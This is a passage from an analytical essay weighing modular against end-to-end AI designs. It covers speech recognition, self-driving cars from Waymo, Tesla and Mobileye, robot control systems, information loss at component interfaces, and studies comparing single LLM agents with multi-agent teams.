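The parts in the middle column were mostly based on categories people use to describe a problem, such as the sounds in a word or the strengths of a position. A network with enough data found better categories, or similar ones that fitted the data more closely. This improved accuracy, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to read a system's intermediate results, as people could with phonemes and phrases. Engineers could no longer look up which sounds a speech recognizer had identified and correct a dictionary entry.

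The surviving parts do different kinds of work. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, so its survival supports his argument. It can also move into the model. In mathematics, AlphaProof ran an explicit search over proof steps, while the general models of 2025 did much of their exploring within their written reasoning. Learning cannot improve on the rules of chess. Lean and Fishtest check results without relying on any theory of how to get them. Unlike the other parts, the language model in speech recognition overlaps with what the main network learns, and it survives only where it has much more data than that network.

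This history suggests that, in the bug-fixing workflow, the ranked list of suspect files is like phonemes, while running the project's tests is closer to checking a proof in Lean. A limit on which files an executor may change resembles the rules of a game. The planner's written plan for the executor is harder to classify. Like a phoneme, it describes the problem in human terms, but people may want a plan to approve even when the system would do better without one, and none of the historical parts had that purpose.

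Developers in these fields had little reason to keep a component for safety. When speech engineers dropped the pronunciation dictionary, they lost some convenience, but nobody was harmed. These cases therefore show what developers do when only accuracy, speed and cost matter. Developers of cars and robots must also consider safety.

### How the cases were chosen

The list of cases is biased toward Sutton's conclusion. Nottingham writes that the bitter lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight", once a new method has replaced years of handmade work. Exact, human-written methods still work well in the route planner of a map application and the software that balances a bank's accounts, but people tend to stop calling such programs AI, so they drop out of its history. Olympiad mathematics also has a clear score, as Breunig noted of Sutton's own fields.

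Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) that games are a poor guide to language, because a chess program can generate all the games it needs, whereas new facts and new ways of speaking have to keep coming from people. She quotes Sutton saying in a 2025 interview that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". On this view, the success of general models in translation and mathematics only partly illustrates the bitter lesson, because they learned from an enormous amount of human translation and mathematics.

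It is also unclear what counts as an example. Nottingham lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a case of computation beating forty years of handmade formulas. But Nottingham also quotes the view that AlphaFold worked only because researchers had spent decades depositing their results in one standardized database. AlphaFold's network was also carefully designed around the geometry of proteins. A skeptic could therefore cite it as evidence against the bitter lesson.

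### Scalable methods are human designs too

Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher, objected to Sutton's essay in 2019 and called his alternative the sweet lesson (unrelated to Hoogland's later essay of that name). According to Li's summary in *Three thoughts on the bitter lesson*, Whiteson argued that many of the methods that make good use of computation are themselves human inventions, including self-play, reinforcement learning and attention (the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of its input). He saw the history of AI as one of trying many human ideas and discarding nearly all of them, and argued that the few that survive matter as much as the computation.

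Sutton could accept much of this, since he asks researchers to build in methods of discovery, and self-play is one. Structures like convolution or Leela's 64 squares are harder cases, because they build in an assumption about the problem and also help a network learn. Sutton gives no rule for such cases, so a division of labor being a human invention is only weak evidence that it will fail. A planner-executor split is a human idea, but so was alpha-beta search, which stayed in use while several generations of chess knowledge were replaced.

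*A Better Lesson*, a related 2019 reply by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that deep learning moves human ingenuity into designing networks and building data sets, and that a fair comparison would count everything each approach requires. His first example was convolution, which lets a vision network recognize an object wherever it appears in an image. He called making a network learn this for itself "pedantic to the extreme" and expected it to increase the resources needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. The following year, the Vision Transformer set new records without convolution, but according to Nottingham it needed more than 300 million training images. Brooks was right that the built-in knowledge saved a lot of data, but if he thought nobody would use that much data to replace it, he was mistaken.

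## Modular and end-to-end systems in self-driving cars and robots

Speech engineers merged their modules into one network, but mistakes are more serious in self-driving cars because they can kill people. Developers of these cars therefore have a reason to keep modules that people can inspect, even if a single network would drive a little better. Companies have now put both kinds of design on public roads. Some of these cars have driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers, but comparing the designs with each other is much harder.

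### From four modules to one network

The classic design for a self-driving car divides the work into four stages. Suppose the car is coming up behind a cyclist who is about to reach a parked van.

1. Perception turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, with the type, position, size and speed of each.
2. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. It might give an 80% chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van.
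3. Planning scores possible paths for the car on safety, legality, comfort and progress, and picks one, such as slowing down and staying behind.
4. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, many times a second.

After a near miss, an engineer working on a modular system can check whether perception missed a cyclist or prediction got the cyclist's swerve wrong. But each stage receives only what the previous one passed on. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks.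 The operator, who should have intervened, was looking at a phone.

An end-to-end driver is a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands or a path. As early as 1989, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van using a low-resolution camera image and a laser range finder.

Before version 12, Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), used neural networks for perception, but much of its planning was handwritten code. Version 12, which reached customers widely in 2024, moved city driving to a single end-to-end network. Tesla said in its release notes that this replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++.

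In an October 2025 post, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said one reason for choosing a single network was that it put Tesla on the right side of the bitter lesson. He gave the examples of a car that waits for chickens to cross the road and another that drives around geese that are just standing there. A classic planner could treat the birds differently only if someone had thought to make the perception module report whether they intend to cross. In a single network, the training signal runs from the driving back to the camera images, so the network can learn whichever distinctions help it drive. Elluswamy added that the network can produce a 3D picture of its surroundings for engineers. That helps with debugging, but it doesn't guarantee that the car drives according to the picture.

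### Waymo's hybrid

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, is the leading driverless taxi company in the United States. It started with a modular design, and people still often treat it as the modular alternative to Tesla. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that early versions had many specialized models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls this kind of design "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. The company now prefers fewer, larger models, so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determines what is relevant, a view close to Sutton's.

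Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design that replaced an earlier, tangled system. The Waymo Foundation Model, a single large model, has two parts that process the scene. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The slower part is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on driving. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the fast part might detect room to pass, while the slower part can signal that the car should turn around. A decoder takes the output of both parts, predicts what other road users will do, and proposes a path for the car.

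The parts of Waymo's model pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model learned to use, and the training signal runs back through all the parts. In that sense, Waymo trains its driver end to end, as Tesla does. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a format that people defined.

This differs from the classic stack, where the planner received only the object list and lost anything missing from it. Waymo's decoder also gets the embeddings, so it can still use information that the list leaves out. This is an easier way to get readable outputs than the systems Ngo considered, which can pass only what people understand. But it gives a weaker guarantee, because the decoder may rely on something in the embeddings that never appears in the list.

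Waymo uses the readable outputs to run simulations, grade the driving, and check the car's plans on the road. A separate onboard validation layer does the checking, testing every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is supposed to act as "a hard backstop". It mostly enforces safety constraints of a kind that Sutton's argument doesn't cover, but it is more than a list of rules. Waymo describes it as an AI-based system that draws on reinforcement learning, presumably because judging whether a path risks a collision requires predicting what other people will do.

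The validation layer may be less independent than it sounds. The decoder that proposes the paths also produces signals for validating them. The same foundation model underlies the simulator in which the driver practices and the "Critic" that grades it. Waymo presents this unity as a strength, but a blind spot in the shared model could affect the driver, the simulator and the Critic. Drexler's cheapest design, where one general model fills every role, has the same problem. Real crashes, rider complaints and human reviewers give Waymo some outside evidence. Neither of its posts gives a figure for how often the validation layer rejects a path, which would help a lot in judging how much the layer matters.

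More computation in training can still improve this design's driving, even when the car's computer stays the same. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them.

Waymo says it tried purely end-to-end designs. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that they fell short of the company's safety standard for a service as large as its own. Waymo hasn't published the results of those tests, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since stricter safety standards would favor a company with a long head start. Still, Waymo had good reason to drop the validation layer if it was only slowing the cars down.

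### A second system that checks the driver

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has argued for decomposed designs since before Tesla's switch. In a 2016 paper, its technology chief, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared end-to-end training with training on meaningful intermediate results. They proved that, in cases they constructed, the end-to-end system needed exponentially more examples to reach very high accuracy. The result assumes that people have chosen good intermediate results, and the need for more examples may matter less to Tesla, whose customers supply a huge number.

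Shashua made a broader case in 2024 for what Mobileye calls a compound AI system. A language model that has to multiply large numbers is better off calling a calculator than learning arithmetic from text, and he thinks driving has similar subproblems. He also argued that end-to-end training moves the handwritten work into choosing the training data. For instance, many drivers roll through stop signs, so engineers have to keep that behavior out of the data.

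Mobileye's best-known rule is a formula for safe following distance, from a 2017 paper on what it calls responsibility-sensitive safety. The car behind travels at speed $v_r$ and the car in front at $v_f$. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max}$ for its whole reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes only gently, at $b_{\min}$. The minimum safe distance is then

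$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose both cars are going 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), with a reaction time of half a second and $a_{\max} = 3$ meters per second squared. If the front car can brake at 8 and the rear car promises only 4, the distance is about 43 meters. If both brake at 6, it is about 16 meters.

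Anyone can check whether a car obeyed this formula without knowing how its network works. But someone has to choose the braking values, and if a car leaves 43 meters in city traffic, other drivers will keep cutting in front of it. So even a precise safety rule depends on some judgment about how people drive, and a company may have to adjust the rule as it learns more.

A checker can only reject a plan, and sometimes the car needs another one. Mobileye's design has a primary system, a guardian that judges whether the primary's plan is valid, and a fallback that takes over if it isn't. Suppose each one is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, and their errors are independent. The car makes a mistake only if two of them fail together, which can happen in three ways, so the rate is about three in 100 million. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because heavy rain can confuse all three at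 once.

Nvidia described a similar arrangement in January 2026 for software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does the core driving, and a classical rule-based stack runs in parallel as a safety guardrail. A pipeline that only has to bring a car to a safe stop can be much cruder than one that has to make a left turn across traffic, so the classical stack might remain useful as a backup long after it stops being competitive at driving. The company pays for the extra engineering and computing, and passengers put up with some unnecessary braking.

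### Miles and crashes in late 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to the company's published safety data. They averaged 3.90 million miles a week from April through June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Waymo had more than 2,500 driverless cars in March (Electrek, 2026) and was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week by August (Electrek, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*).

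Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and human crashes from police records, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the human injury rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be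 about 74% lower.

In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found a somewhat smaller difference. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would at least possibly have reported 22% of them to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle, but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind, which depends more on the other driver.

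The study behind these figures included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and its judgments about them were subjective. About half of the cars in those crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt, which lowers Waymo's injury rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars still drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. But the difference is large under both methods, and I see no plausible correction that would reverse it.

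Tesla's record is shorter and harder to interpret. Its robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard, and as late as March 2026 only one car at a time was running without a monitor. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to February, a rate several times that of human drivers. The comparison is rough because it compares city driving with a national average. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of the crashes, calling them confidential business information.

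In July Tesla announced that its cars had driven a total of 380,000 miles without a monitor, and by October they were covering more than that in a week. When they drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in the week ending October 18, Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average of 406,000 miles a week in that city. Tesla's best week across all cities came to 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average across all its cities.

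Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on October 22. According to a machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometers (about 3.1 million miles) with no injuries or airbag deployments, and Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. If those numbers are right, luck is very unlikely to explain the lack of injuries, because the chance of seeing no injury crashes when nine are expected is about one in 8,000. But we can't tell from them whether Tesla is safer than Waymo. At Waymo's injury rate, we would expect about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, with a one-in-eight chance of none. Serious injuries are so rare that we can learn almost nothing about them from 3.1 million miles.

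The definition of a driverless mile also affects the result. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometers an hour, while the two with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. If it did not, Tesla would have had to average more than a million miles a week since mid-October to reach that total from 3.1 million, about twice its best week until then.

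### What the comparison can show about architecture

Suppose that more data eventually shows Waymo's cars to be safer than Tesla's. The companies differ in so many other ways that this would say little about the value of modules or validation layers:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Detailed maps | Yes, as an extra input | Not required |
| Main source of driving data | Its own driverless cars | Customers' cars, with a driver responsible |
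| Remote help | Staff who assist the cars | Staff who sometimes intervene |
| Main business | Driverless rides | Selling cars |

Sensors are probably the most important difference between Tesla and Waymo. Elluswamy said in July that Tesla had shown "you can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Waymo found in training that its models' perception was much better with all three types of sensor than with any one removed. Either company could be right about sensors and wrong about architecture, since a developer can feed lidar data into an end-to-end network.

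Remote help is the hardest difference to measure, and it matters because a car that gets help whenever it is unsure can have a good record even with a mediocre driving system. Federal crash data don't distinguish staff who advise a car from staff who steer it, as Teoh and colleagues complain. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a pseudonymous blog that is very critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal reports on the company's robotaxis.

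Waymo calls improving driver assistance into full autonomy "a false summit," and this warning is also mostly about data. Waymo argues that a system matures only when nobody is there to catch its mistakes, because human supervisors resolve situations that the system would otherwise have to handle. A company with an end-to-end network could accept this argument and collect driverless miles, as Tesla is now doing.

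Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, is a reason to be cautious about crediting lidar and detailed maps for a robotaxi program's success. It also used both, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023 and the program never recovered. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were possibly serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Cruise didn't publish enough mileage data for them to calculate a crash rate.

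A proper test of the architecture would keep the sensors, maps and training data the same and remove one piece, such as the validation layer. Waymo could do this in simulation and publish how many collisions the layer prevents and how often it brakes unnecessarily. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence shows only that readable intermediate outputs and a separate check on decisions don't make a system uncompetitive at present, since Waymo's system has both and led the market in late 2026. Waymo reached that position by giving up most of its handmade modules, as Sutton would have advised, so its example doesn't support a fully human-specified pipeline. Given Tesla's rapid growth, it is also unclear whether Waymo's remaining structure will still be worth keeping in five years.

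### Robots with a slow model and a fast one

Speed is another reason to divide a robot's control system. A robot hand needs corrections more often than a large model can produce them. The humanoid robot company Figure addressed this in its Helix system, announced in February 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene and the request 7 to 9 times a second, while a network with 80 million parameters controls the upper body 200 times a second. A hand moving at one meter per second travels about 12 centimeters between updates from the large model, but only half a centimeter between updates from the small one.

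Waymo has the same problem. It wrote in August 2026 that vision-language models reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control. It calls its arrangement "thinking fast and slow", after Daniel Kahneman's book about human psychology. The reason for the design is the time a large network takes to run, which applies whether or not people think this way, although the name makes the design sound like the "how we think we think" that Sutton warned against.

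Faster chips may not eliminate the split. They will let today's large models run fast enough to control a robot hand, but they will also make it possible to run larger models, which will again be too slow for that job. The split would disappear only if larger models stopped being better at understanding the task, or if one network learned to use a lot of computation on some decisions and very little on others.

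Splitting a robot's control system into two models for speed doesn't necessarily make the robot easier to oversee. In Figure's Helix, the large model sends the small one a list of numbers that a person couldn't read. Figure trained the two models together, end to end, with the training signal running back from the small model into the large one. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, introduced in September 2025, uses ordinary language instead. One model plans the task and gives a second model instructions, such as to pick up a particular object, and the second model turns them into movement. A person could read those instructions and stop the robot before it acted on one, although a sentence can't convey everything about how to hold a full cup.

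Neither kind of message protects someone standing next to the robot if the fast model swings an arm too hard. Engineers usually limit the speed and force of each joint at a lower level, with ordinary code or hardware. These limits work without information about the task, and the robot's makers can replace both models without changing the limits.

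## What is lost at the interfaces between components

Gemini Robotics 1.5 loses information when its planning model writes its instructions as sentences, and any system made of parts can lose information in a similar way. A theorem limits how much later parts can recover, and experiments on speech, question answering and AI agents give some idea of how much the losses matter.

### The data processing inequality

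The mutual information between two things, written $I(X;Y)$, is the amount by which learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose one component computes a message $Z$ from an input $X$ alone, and another computes an output $Y$ from $Z$ alone. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

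$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

In words, the output can't contain more information about the input than the message did, however capable the component that produces it.

Suppose the crash in the settings loader could come from any of four files, all equally likely. Identifying the right one takes two bits. A component finds the right file but reports only which of two folders it is in. Each folder holds two of the four files, so the message carries one bit. An executor that has only this message will open the right file half the time, and using a better model as the executor won't help.

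Interfaces can also lose a component's uncertainty. Suppose a speech recognizer processes a doctor's recorded instructions and rates the new dose, in milligrams, as 55% likely to be "fifty" and 45% likely to be "fifteen". Later the doctor says whether the new dose is higher or lower than the current 20 milligrams, which settles the question. If the recognizer passes on both candidates, a translation program can use the later sentence to choose the right one. If it passes on only its top guess, the program receives the wrong number 45% of the time. The program may detect that "fifty" contradicts the later sentence, but it can only work out that the dose is below 20 milligrams, not that it is 15.

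Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem to AI agents. A single agent works from its full context $C$, which includes its own earlier reasoning. In a multi-agent system, later agents work from messages $M$ that earlier agents wrote using that context. If $P_e$ is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve from the information it has, then

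$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M).$$

The proof resembles Gwern's argument that an agent can do whatever a tool can. A system with the whole context could write the same message and answer from it alone, so having the context can't be a disadvantage.

This result describes the best possible use of information, and real models fall short of that. It also favors end-to-end systems less than it seems to, because each layer of a neural network computes its output from the layer before, so a single network can also lose information at every layer. End-to-end training adjusts each layer to keep what helps the final result, whereas at a hand-built interface a person decides in advance what the message will contain.

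### When little is lost

A hand-off costs nothing if the message keeps everything the task needs. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, makes this precise for systems that first turn speech into a transcript and then give the transcript to a language model, an arrangement called a cascade. If $A$ is the audio, $T$ the transcript and $L$ the correct answer, the loss is

$$\Delta I = I(A;L) - I(T;L).$$

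The loss should be close to zero for sorting news stories by topic, because the words are enough, but larger for detecting sarcasm, because the transcript leaves out tone of voice.

The theorem also doesn't apply in this form when the receiving component has another source of information. For example, an executor that can read the project's files can check the plan against the code, whereas a manager that delegates tasks to workers has only their summaries.

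Finally, a model may not be able to use its whole context. If the relevant lines are buried among thousands of irrelevant ones, the model may miss them, and a one-page summary might serve it better even though it contains less information. Tran and Kiela's proof that a message can't beat the full context assumes that the model uses that context perfectly, so a message may still work better for a real model that doesn't.

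### Speech with and without a transcript

Speech is a good test because engineers have built both cascades and direct models, which answer from audio without a separate transcript. Billa compared four direct models with cascades that used Whisper, a speech recognizer from OpenAI. On news topics, sentiment and commonsense questions, the strongest cascade beat all three open-weight direct models by 2 to 18 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from its language model, which none of the direct models used.

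Billa therefore also built cascades around the same language models that the direct models used. Ultravox, a direct model based on Meta's Llama, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The direct models that Billa examined had, in effect, learned to produce a transcript internally. He could find the words of the transcript in their internal layers, and the models needed that text information to do the tasks.

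Direct access to the audio helped less than it could in theory. On sarcasm in clips from television shows, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.1% against 60.0% for the strongest cascade, a gain we would expect when tone matters. But the two tied on recognizing emotions, and the open-weight models did no better than the cascade on emotions and at most one point better on sarcasm. With background talk as loud as the speaker, Gemini's sentiment score dropped 10.2 points and the cascade's dropped 2.6. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, so it could handle noise that the direct models could not.

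In speech translation, too, a cascade of separate models loses accuracy at the interface but remains competitive. *PiDA* (2026) found that English translations of Vietnamese recordings scored 6.79 to 10.64 BLEU points lower when made from the speech recognizer's output than from a clean transcript. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of the drop occurs because the translation models were trained on clean text, while the recognizer's output is full of errors.

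Even so, *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami et al., 2026) found no overall winner among 1,248 combinations of system and language pair. The best and worst designs were within a few points of each other on translation quality, but more than 30% apart on how natural the speech sounded and how well it preserved the speaker's voice. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that cascades did best in the 2025 edition of a simultaneous translation competition. In *OmniFusion* (2025), the best cascade had the highest overall quality score when it could process the full recording without a time limit, but an end-to-end model nearly matched it and made fewer severe errors.

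For sign languages, direct translation mostly works better than translation through text. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) compared a direct model with a cascade through text for American, Chinese and German signing. On one set of inputs, the direct model scored about 2 BLEU points higher in five of the six directions. It also took 270 milliseconds on average, against 698 for the cascade. Text probably records the use of space and facial expression poorly, so more is lost in converting signing to text than in converting speech read from a script.

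These results are consistent with the theorem, which limits what a cascade can achieve but doesn't determine which of two imperfect systems performs better. A cascade loses information at the transcript but gains from parts that were each trained on far more data. As with the separate language models still used in speech recognition, the cascade's advantage would shrink if developers had enough paired data to train a direct model equally well. Most of the direct models in these comparisons are well behind the current leading models.

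### Errors that multiply

A chain of components can fail because it loses information or because errors compound. Compounding errors also made long tasks hard for early autonomous agents. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds only about 60% of the time.

A checker between steps improves this a lot. Suppose it catches 80% of errors, raises no false alarms and allows one retry. A step then succeeds either at the first attempt or after a caught error and a successful retry:

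$$0.95 + (0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.95) = 0.988.$$

Ten such steps succeed about 89% of the time, since $0.988^{10} \approx 0.89$.

The hand-offs might cause errors. If each one adds a 1% chance of a misunderstanding, a step succeeds about 94% of the time, and the unchecked chain's success rate falls from 60% to 54%. With the same checker, it still reaches 86%. With these invented numbers, checking the work raises the success rate much more than the hand-offs lower it.

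The calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If a step failed because the model misread the bug report, the same model will probably misread it again. The checker can then stop the process and alert someone, which is useful, but it can't raise the success rate. False alarms also cost money, because they send good work back to be redone.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes that several agents do each step and the system accept their consensus. With three agents that are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, a majority is right 99.3% of the time, and all ten steps of a ten-step task succeed about 93% of the time, for three times the computation. But independent errors are as doubtful here as they were for Drexler's proposers and critics. Billa's two systems processed the audio differently and still made nearly identical mistakes on news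 topics, because they contained the same language model.

A single agent's errors also accumulate over a long task. The agent can revise an earlier decision, which a fixed sequence like *Agentless* can't do, but it may also build on the mistake without noticing. Splitting the work doesn't create the problem of compounding errors, but it does change where they can be caught.

### Teams of agents on matched budgets

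Many comparisons favor teams of agents because the teams use more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by using the same prompts and tools and a matched amount of computation across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, both alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In debating teams, all the agents exchange messages. In orchestrated teams, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. Hybrid teams also have an orchestrator but allow some direct messages between workers.

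| Design | Average success | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 58% |
| Debating team | 47.7% | 263% |
| Orchestrated team | 46.3% | 285% |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 515% |

On average, three of the four kinds of team did about as well as a single agent but needed several times as many turns. Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, orchestrated teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. This work divides naturally, since one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third studies the effect on operations.

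On PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best kind of team 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. A single agent made a wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. When the computation budget is fixed, each message about who does what leaves less for the task.

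Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed the task only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figures also did little to predict performance once the analysis included the other measurements, such as efficiency.

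Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This held in 15 of 16 cases on two benchmarks of coding and command-line work, but the statistical evidence for the general rule is weaker, and Kim and colleagues treat the statistical term behind it as suggestive. If the rule is roughly right, any given division of labor will stop helping as models improve, and teams will remain useful mainly on tasks that are still hard. The researcher who summarized Drexler's report expected something similar.

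Tran and Kiela's experiment isolates the loss caused by messages between agents more directly. Models from three families, working alone or in teams, answered questions that require combining several facts, with between 100 and 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the five team designs averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents averaged 42.6% and the three best team designs were within one percentage point of them. Teams led only at 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning.

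The design closest to a single agent was a fixed sequence of workers, which also reasoned step by step but wrote out its intermediate results as messages. It scored three to four points lower than the single agent at every budget of 1,000 tokens or more. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the sequence wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the workers' reasoning but not in the final answer. Single agents also lost correct answers this way, but less often, in 9 of the 72.

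Tran and Kiela then deliberately damaged the context. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequence of workers was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't give the sequence a clear lead at any level. So splitting the work can help when the context is misleading, but may not be worthwhile when the context is only longer or has had text removed.

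The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Tran and Kiela's questions require a chain of facts and no tools, so there is little to do in parallel, while Kim and colleagues' financial tasks benefit from searching in several places at once. Both studies give the designs they compare equal computation, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the design, but developers don't have to do this. A company may be willing to pay for three times as much computation if a team of agents finishes a report sooner or makes fewer mistakes. Tran and Kiela also don't consider safety benefits, which might justify a loss of three or four points.

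### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, and sorts the failures into 14 types. About 44% of the failures came from system design problems, such as agents ignoring their assigned roles, 32% from misalignment between agents, and 24% from poor checking of the results.

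In one example, an agent operating a phone learned what format a login name needed but didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login attempts kept failing. The missing fact would have fit in one sentence of a readable message, so the failure was in choosing what to say.

These percentages include failures that don't come from splitting a system into agents, because single agents also ignore instructions and fail to check their work. Only misalignment between agents is specific to teams. Cemri and colleagues raised one system's success rate by 9.4% with clearer role descriptions and by 15.6% with an added check against the overall goal. They expected that better models alone wouldn't eliminate these failures, because even a group of capable people can fail if it is badly organized.

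Some hand-offs fail simply because a message is in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) found that this caused between 22% and 57% of one system's failures, depending on the benchmark. The system used a small model that is now old, and newer models follow formats much better, so these failures are probably much rarer now.

Overconfidence may last longer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the system settled on a confident estimate. As in the example of the doctor's recording, the hand-off kept the conclusion but dropped how uncertain it was.

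New kinds of failure appear when agents keep private information or work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists undiscovered capability, which has no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. It also lists a failure that ordinary teams share, delegation without integration, in which an agent hands out work but doesn't use the result.

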